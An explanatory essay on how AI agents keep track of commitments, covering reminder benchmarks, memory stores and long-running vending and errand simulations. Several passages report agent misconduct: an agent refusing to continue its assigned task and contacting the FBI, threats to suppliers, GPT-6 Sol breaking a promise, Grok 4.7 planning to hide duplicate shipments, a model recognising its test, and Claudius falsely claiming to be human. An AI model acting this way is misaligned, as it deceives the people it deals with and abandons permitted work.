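Outside the coding tasks, the models' instructions included a general hint to watch for "an object left somewhere they might forget", approaching deadlines, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks. TriggerBench therefore tests whether a model can follow a standing instruction to look out for the user. An assistant without that instruction would presumably speak up less often.

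### Speaking up and staying quiet

GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the expected reminder. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with each of two human annotators more than 93% of the time. The conversations averaged only about 2,500 tokens.

| Model | Plain: gave the reminder | Overloaded: gave the reminder | Resolved: stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
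| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning missed almost no plain cases, but in 56% of the resolved cases it reminded users of something they had already dealt with. It still had the best overall score, 83%. That is only six points more than an assistant would get by giving the right reminder every time, needed or not, because 77% of the tasks call for one. If plain and resolved cases counted equally, Qwen3-235B-Thinking would lead with 78%, and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning would get 71%, slightly less than GPT-4o.

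Zhang and colleagues suspect that the most proactive models have learned to remind users every time. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since GPT-5.2 raised about as many false alarms without it. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they described a heads-up as better than letting the user forget.

The researchers also tested different instructions on a sample of 260 tasks. When they told GPT-4o to remind at the slightest hint of relevance, its plain score rose from 60% to 88%, but its rate of correct silence in resolved cases fell from 88% to 53%. When they warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, its rate of correct silence rose from 42% to 55%, but its overloaded score fell from 92% to 57%. A developer can use the prompt to choose which mistake an assistant makes more often. The right choice depends on the stakes, and an unnecessary reminder about a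 cello takes a few seconds of the passenger's time.

### Knowing where the cello is

When an assistant doesn't mention the cello, it may have lost the fact or failed to use it. To tell which, the researchers added 440 recall questions, such as "Where is the cello located?", to the same conversations. A model that answers correctly but gives no reminder has kept the fact and failed to use it.

They then lengthened the conversations with unrelated dialogues. GPT-4o still answered at least 98% of the recall questions at every length up to 100,000 tokens, but its reminder rate fell from over 90%, when it saw only the remark and the trigger, to under 40%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's reminder rate fell from 96% to 44%.

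The recall questions are rather easy. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly from the short conversation, and they removed any filler containing the key words, so little else in the history could be confused with the right answer. Recall would probably be lower in a real history that mentions a cello several times. The question also includes the word "cello", while an assistant that reads "I've arrived" has to think of the cello without that cue. Even so, the gap is good evidence that GPT-4o usually still had the fact but didn't connect it to the trigger.

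The next table shows how three models' scores changed when the conversations grew to about 40,000 tokens.

| Model | Plain | Overloaded | Resolved: stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% → 51% | 37% → 23% | 77% → 72% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 93% → 62% | 64% → 35% | 63% → 67% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% → 93% | 92% → 78% | 44% → 40% |

GPT-5.2 lost much less than the others, so newer models may largely avoid this problem at 40,000 tokens. But many agents now work with far longer histories, and TriggerBench reports no results for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens.

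Longer contexts also did little harm when the trigger repeated words from the earlier remark. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the reminders in the logical adherence tasks, where the trigger relates fairly directly to the remark, as a sushi order does to a limit on takeout orders.

### Asking for a reminder

The researchers turned the users' remarks into requests by adding sentences such as "If I seem to have forgotten about that, please give me a heads-up." The added sentences didn't reveal when the reminder would be due. This table gives GPT-4.1's scores on the plain tasks, first when the user only mentioned the fact and then when they asked for a reminder.

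| Dimension | Short conversation | 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| State-tracking | 57% → 100% | 31% → 81% |
| Temporal grounding | 59% → 81% | 26% → 58% |
| Logical adherence | 96% → 99% | 90% → 98% |
| Attention recovery | 96% → 98% | 73% → 89% |

One extra sentence greatly improved results in the first two dimensions but caused somewhat more false alarms in the resolved state-tracking cases. It therefore helps if users say when they expect to forget something. A passenger who doesn't expect to forget the cello won't say so, but an agent could compensate by writing down, when it hears the remark, that the user may need a reminder.

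Even replying to the remark seems to help. In the main tests, the models read a prewritten conversation. When GPT-4o instead wrote its own reply to the user's remark, it gave the reminder more often later.

### When something else needs an answer

Most models gave the reminder less often when the same message contained a second request. GPT-4o's rate fell from 63% to 22%, even though the researchers left the original trigger unchanged.

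Models can also drop an instruction within a single answer. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, and then added a second task to the same prompt. With the writing task alone, the models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers. Adding the second task lowered that rate by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

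Compliance tended to fall most for rules about the end of an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points when the prompt also contained a maths problem, although there were only six prompts for each type of rule. Bans on commas or particular words held up well. Gamage found the opposite pattern over a long debugging session, in which models broke a ban on bullet points but kept including a required number. The details of the rule and the task therefore probably matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition.

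Mittal classified 187 answers in which the model did the second task correctly but broke a rule it had followed before. Some of these don't look like forgetting. In one case, the model had to write a song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then summarize a news article. It ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below. The checker marked this as a failure, but many people would also have thought the rule applied only to the song.

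When Mittal highlighted the rule and repeated a reminder at the end, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this prompt also left out the original writing task, so the models had one task instead of two. In a separate test with up to five rules at once, adding only the reminder raised compliance by an average of 2 to 6 points. With five rules and three maths problems, o4-mini followed all five rules in about a third of its answers. A general reminder therefore probably helps much less than the first result suggests.

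Zhang and colleagues tested a heavier distraction by placing one of the 30 problems from AIME-2025, a US mathematics competition, between the remark and the trigger in each of 100 scenarios. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had to solve the problem first, and its full reasoning stayed in the conversation. It gave the reminder in about 76% of cases when the reasoning took around 3,000 tokens, but in only about 40% when it took around 50,000.

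Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 where it solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 where it didn't. The researchers conclude that reminders measure a model's "spare reasoning capacity", which a hard problem uses up. The evidence for this is thin. Even if the runs were independent, the 9-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 19 points, and they weren't independent because they shared the same few problems. The wrong answers also came mainly from the hardest problems, which may differ in other ways.

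In the experiment, reminders became rarer as the reasoning in the conversation grew longer, at least for this model. The researchers had altered the chat format to keep that reasoning, so an assistant whose harness clears old reasoning may be less affected.

### Why searching for similar text fails

Once a conversation no longer fits in the context window, an assistant has to find the remark about the cello in a memory store. Most stores search by similarity. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software fetches the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the latest message. The numbers for "I've arrived" are not close to those for a remark about a cello and a trunk, so the search can miss it.

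In three of TriggerBench's dimensions, at least 94% of the triggers share no content words with the earlier remark. In the state-tracking tasks, the average similarity between the remark and the trigger was 0.48 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The remark was just as similar to the unrelated messages in between.

One user mentions that she and her partner always drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 p.m. After an afternoon of sorting camera files, she asks what time it is. An assistant that fetched the six most similar messages found only messages about photography, so it told her it was 4:35 and congratulated her on her progress, without mentioning the toast.

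An extra request makes the search worse, because the software then looks for text that resembles the request. When it fetched six messages, it found the relevant remark in 72% of plain state-tracking tasks but 24% of overloaded ones. For temporal grounding, the rate fell from 57% to 15%. These conversations averaged about 17 messages, so picking six earlier ones at random would have found the remark nearly 40% of the time.

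The researchers compared four memory systems, all using GPT-4.1, with the same model reading the whole conversation.

| What GPT-4.1 had | Plain | Overloaded | Resolved: stayed silent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, no memory system | 73% | 37% | 77% | 60.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 69% | 28% | 63% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 (short facts extracted by a model) | 71% | 34% | 56% | 53.2% |
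| A-Mem (linked notes) | 51% | 23% | 56% | 41.4% |
| Always-visible notes and an archive | 75% | 54% | 55% | 62.3% |

The last system is a simplified version of Letta. After each message, a model decides whether to add anything to a page of notes, which can hold up to 2,000 characters and appears in every prompt. Everything else goes into an archive that the system searches by similarity. The page included the anniversary toast, so this assistant told the user she had ten minutes left.

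With an always-visible note, the model scored two points higher than with the whole conversation. The gain was small because the model gave many more reminders in overloaded cases but also raised false alarms in 45% of resolved cases, compared with 23% with the whole conversation. The note keeps prompting the model even after the user has dealt with the matter.

The notes also depended on which facts the model selected. They contained 93% of the facts in the plain temporal grounding tasks, such as a toast at 4:45, but only 33% of those in the state-tracking tasks, such as a cello in a trunk. The cello is easier to leave out because it looks like small talk rather than an appointment.

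These conversations were short enough for GPT-4.1 to read in full, which gave the version without a memory system an advantage it would lose at a context reset. An agent starting a new session has to rely on one of the memory stores. Always-visible notes did best of the four tested here, but they only help in a new session if the harness loads them again.

### How false alarms grow with the store

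A search always returns something, so an assistant that speaks without being asked also has to decide whether the best match is good enough to mention. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, show why this gets harder as the store grows. Suppose the assistant speaks whenever its best match exceeds a threshold, and nothing in the store is relevant. With N independent memories and an acceptable false-alarm rate of α, each memory may exceed the threshold with a probability of only about

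p ≈ −ln(1 − α) / N

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each irrelevant memory can cause a false alarm only about 1 time in 160 with 8 memories stored, and 1 time in 40,000 with 2,048. In Chen and Wang's tests on long chat histories, a similarity threshold set for 8 memories produced false alarms 87% of the time with 2,048. When they tightened the threshold to keep false alarms near 5%, the share of relevant memories retrieved fell from 71% to 8%.

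They also tried this approach on TriggerBench's own conversations. With false alarms at about 4%, a refined similarity score found the relevant remark in only 5% to 9% of cases. It triggered a reminder in 14% to 17% of cases where the matter was already resolved, more often than when the store contained nothing relevant. As with the cancelled insurance call in PM-Bench, similarity didn't show that the matter was settled.

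### Preparing the connection in advance

Two later systems store information about when a memory will matter, so that the trigger doesn't have to resemble it. Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, keeps a ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition, much like the records in the Prospective Intention Store. When an entry falls due, the memories linked to it move up in the search results:

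score = similarity × (1 + W × b)

Here b is 1 if a memory belongs to an unresolved entry that is now due and 0 otherwise, and W sets the size of the boost, normally 0.3. With the boost, a memory with a similarity of 0.40 would rise to 0.52, which may be enough to rank it above the messages about photography. This calculation doesn't require a language model when the user writes.

TriggerBench's data weren't yet available, so Groff built a similar set of 175 tasks. In 22 hard cases, ordinary search never placed the right memory among its top five results, while the boosted search did so in 21. Ordinary search was almost certain to fail these cases, because Groff defined a case as hard if ordinary search ranked the memory in the lower half of the conversation. In 74 easier cases, boosting raised the share with the right memory in the top five from 55% to 100%. The system never boosted a resolved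 commitment in 53 tests.

Groff filled the ledger with correct entries taken from the test's own answers, so these results show what a perfect ledger could do. The step that would extract entries from a conversation, including from a casual remark about a cello, doesn't exist yet. The rules for matching conditions also missed 3 of 16 reworded triggers. The tests measure only whether the search finds the memory, not whether an assistant then gives the reminder.

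Only 17% to 29% of Groff's scenarios were hard for ordinary similarity search, which suggests that it is adequate more often than TriggerBench implies. A language model wrote the scenarios, so the proportion could differ among real users.

ProMemAgent, which Xu and colleagues presented in October 2026, tries to handle remarks and events that nobody has marked as commitments. It is designed for assistants that follow a user's day through a wearable camera, a microphone and phone notifications. If a user runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery store, it would work roughly as follows:

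1. A model records that the oat milk has run out and writes cues for the future, such as the user being near a grocery store. Some cues describe situations and others give times.
2. As new events arrive, the model checks whether they change the stored facts. If someone else buys oat milk, the system links that event to the original one.
3. When the user passes a store, the software compares the current scene with the stored cues as well as with the past events themselves. It fetches up to ten events, including the latest linked developments.
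4. A second model reads these events and decides whether to say anything.

The researchers built 1,000 timelines of 200 events each and tested ProMemAgent on about 400 of them. Every scenario had four versions: one where the user needed help, one with no opportunity to act, one where the problem was already solved, and one where it had never arisen. In this test the assistants read descriptions of the events.

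| | ProMemAgent | GPT-5.4 reading the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Set-F1 | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Needs it responded to correctly | 66.7% | 77.2% |
| False alarms when silence was right | 4.3% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 helped with more of the users' needs, but ProMemAgent gave far fewer reminders. Searching with the stored cues found the original event in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary similarity search. Without the cues that describe situations, this fell to 47%. Without the links to later events, the search found just as many original events, but false alarms rose to 14.7% because the assistant more often acted on problems that were already solved.

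The comparison with GPT-5.4 isn't quite even, because the researchers had trained ProMemAgent's second model, a small version of Qwen3, on other scenarios from the same benchmark, while GPT-5.4 had no such training. But ProMemAgent scored 74.0% on three categories of everyday life left out of its training, so what it learned wasn't limited to the categories it trained on. With real video and audio, ProMemAgent's score fell to 65.5% and GPT-5.4's to 55.2%.

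Writing cues for every event can also use a lot of tokens. T-Mem, another system that prepares cues in advance, used more than 20 times as many as PRO-MEMORY in Bei and colleagues' tests on PM-Bench. An assistant can't know during the taxi ride which remark the passenger will later forget, so most of the cues it writes will never be needed.

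## A simulated shop run for months from notes (Vending-Bench)

The assistant in TriggerBench has to remember things a user mentioned, but an agent that runs a business makes most of its commitments itself. It orders stock, must put the goods on sale when they arrive, and owes fees in the meantime. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a simulated vending-machine business that the company Andon Labs built to test whether agents can keep meeting these commitments for months.

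The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find wholesalers, order by email, wait a few days for delivery, stock the vending machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent does the physical jobs on its instructions. Each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

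In most of the experiments, the harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. Older text dropped out without a summary, so the agent needed notes for anything it wanted to keep. It had three places to write them:

- a scratchpad for free text;
- a key-value store, which files each note under a name;
- a vector database, which finds notes by similarity of meaning.

The agent had to decide when to read these notes, whereas Anthropic's coding agents read their progress file at the start of every session. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of them. Backlund and Petersson think the writing may still have helped it reason. A human who played the game for five hours used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which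 a player has to look up again.

### The delivery that hadn't arrived yet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had one of the most spectacular failures, in a run that lasted only about 18 simulated days. It went roughly like this:

1. The agent ordered goods and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date.
2. It assumed the goods had arrived before they had, and told the second agent to stock the machine. The second agent reported errors because the goods weren't in storage.
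3. The agent didn't wait or check again later. It also had a rule wrong, and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees.
4. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to executives who didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business.
5. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. Since the agent believed the business had closed, it took the fee for theft and reported it to the FBI.
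6. The harness kept sending the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The agent refused because "the business is dead", and eventually sent empty replies.

By its own count, the agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Backlund and Petersson found the same mistake behind most of the failures they examined. The agents treated an order as delivered as soon as the expected date began, but the goods could arrive later that day. The task needed an event-based trigger rather than a time-based one, and the simulation provided one by emailing the agent when the goods were in storage. A better note would have read "restock when the delivery email comes; if it hasn't come by the day after the expected date, check the storage and ask the supplier."

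Trying to restock half a day early should be harmless, but it led the run to fail because the agent explained the error with a false belief, which then became part of the history it read at every later step. Giving up was consistent with what the agent believed, by Cohen and Levesque's definition. The harness's repeated message didn't help because it contained no new information about the delivery, but a list of what was in storage might have helped.

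Other models made the same mistake but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini also tried to track down an order it wrongly thought was missing, then typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storage once, too early, and sent its supplier daily threats, ending with one second's notice of legal action. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure too, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

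### Did the agents forget?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns, but each of their two pieces of evidence is weaker than it looks.

In its first test, Vending-Bench gave GPT-4o mini a history of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with longer histories did worse. If forgetting were the main problem, a longer history should have helped. But this was one weak model with five runs per setting, and its results varied a lot. A longer history may also reduce forgetting but worsen context rot.

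For the second, they compared the average day on which each model's window filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stopped (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
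| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two is only 0.17 across all nine models, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. The higher correlation isn't good evidence of forgetting either, because both measures depend on how quickly an agent gets through its messages. An agent that uses more messages per day fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days, so the two measures would tend to rise together even if memory made no difference.

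The order of events is more informative. The comparison was meant to test whether long inputs alone explain the decline. If they did, agents should get worse while the window is filling. Seven of the nine models stopped selling only after it was full, three of them within a week, which counts against that explanation. An agent starts to lose old text only once the window is full, so this is roughly the pattern forgetting would produce, although a fatal mistake at a random moment could also produce it.

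The failed runs are the best support for the conclusion. Sonnet's agent knew about its order and the date but misjudged whether the goods had arrived. In the six-link chain from Monday to Thursday, the first three links held and the failure occurred at the fourth.

That doesn't rule out forgetting in other runs. The abstract lists "forgetting orders" among the causes of failure, and o3-mini let long stretches of days pass without ordering or restocking. An agent that fills a scratchpad but never opens it has also effectively forgotten its commitments. To settle the question, someone would have to put the lost orders back into the context and see whether the agent resumes work, as Chen did with lost rules in ConstraintRot.

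### Later scores and what they measure

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business was worth $2,218 on average at the end of a run, compared with $844 for the human player. Andon Labs has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and scores only the agent's bank balance. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the harness trims the history at 69,000 tokens, so the agent still can't see most of the year.

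GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, while all the 2025 models became much less active after about 120 days. Deliveries are also less predictable now, so the leading models probably no longer collapse when one is late. But the score also measures other skills, such as finding low prices, and an agent that restocked punctually from an expensive supplier would still rank low. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised the test, recalled details from the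 paper, suspected that its trading partners were fake, and placed orders too small for wholesale prices.

Scoring by bank balance can even reward an agent for breaking a promise. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to take off sale, which Andon Labs lists as misconduct. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Stronger models therefore carry rules through the year in their notes, including unethical ones.

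The published scores don't show how often these agents read their notes. Experiments on other tasks suggest that stronger models are more selective about what they write down. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) describes one in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer model kept ten, mostly plans and rules it had tested, and got much further. Selecting which notes to read can still fail. In another case, software stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before the agent saw the task, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of 154 occasions.

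*AutoVend*, a benchmark that Shi, Li and colleagues published in October 2026, removes the uncertainty about deliveries that caused the 2025 agents to fail. One agent runs 20 machines for 180 days and has a notebook that survives compaction. Every order arrives exactly three days later, before the agent starts its day, and a daily report lists the stock still in transit, so the agent can safely use an expected date as a trigger. Yet four of the five agents made less money than a simple program with fixed reordering rules. The researchers found that agents had trouble learning from feedback and managing what they had already committed to buying. Even when an agent remembers an order and knows when it will arrive, it still has to work out how much more to buy.

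### Promises to real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried this with a real shop in 2025. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It took requests from employees over Slack and kept notes.

Claudius didn't reliably stick to its own decisions. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of the plan, or given in when the next customer asked. Anthropic named memory as a substantial challenge but also thought training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

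The notes weren't always accurate. After Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, its notes included a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened.

Claudius also promised overly optimistic delivery times. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the developers made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most useful changes and compares such procedures to an institutional memory. The procedure acted earlier than a reminder would, because it stopped Claudius from making promises it couldn't keep.

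The shop's weekly losses mostly disappeared in this phase, but the developers had also switched to newer models, improved the prompts, and added a reminder tool and a database of customers and orders. Employees had also grown tired of haggling. So we can't tell how much the procedure contributed, and Anthropic doesn't report how many promises Claudius kept before and after it.

Adding a second AI agent as chief executive was less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. A checklist on prices and delivery times doesn't cover whether a commitment is legal.

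### Weeks of personal errands

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, tests personal assistants over similarly long periods. Its 200 tasks include planning a family trip, pursuing a rental dispute and coordinating a renovation. Each task typically covers about a month of simulated time. The agents run on OpenClaw's harness and can use email, a calendar, notes and other services.

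The agent gets no notice of about a fifth of the events. A flight it booked in the first week may be delayed in the fourth, and the agent will find out only if it checks the booking again. If it relied on the departure time in its notes, it would repeat the vending agents' mistake.

The score is the weighted share of checks an agent passes, such as whether it met a deadline or stayed within budget. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 32.5 out of 100, and the other six models scored between 21 and 30. Checks on record-keeping and persistence accounted for roughly 22% of all failures. This figure is imprecise because the researchers sorted the checks by keywords in their names. Some of these failures may also reflect strict scoring, since the agents did write things down, but rarely in the specific, linked form the checks required.

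All seven models did worse as the tasks went on. Claude Opus 5 passed 52% of the step-by-step checks in the first third of the timeline and 38% in the last third. Forgetting could explain the drop, but later checks also depend on changes the agent may have missed earlier, so one oversight can cause several failures.

The number of simulated days had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). The number of stages, the points at which the agent has to act or the scorer checks its work, had a weak negative correlation with it (−0.26). Two quiet weeks may count as a single stage, and an agent that does nothing in that time adds nothing to its history. The amount of work between storing a commitment and acting on it probably matters more than the number of days.
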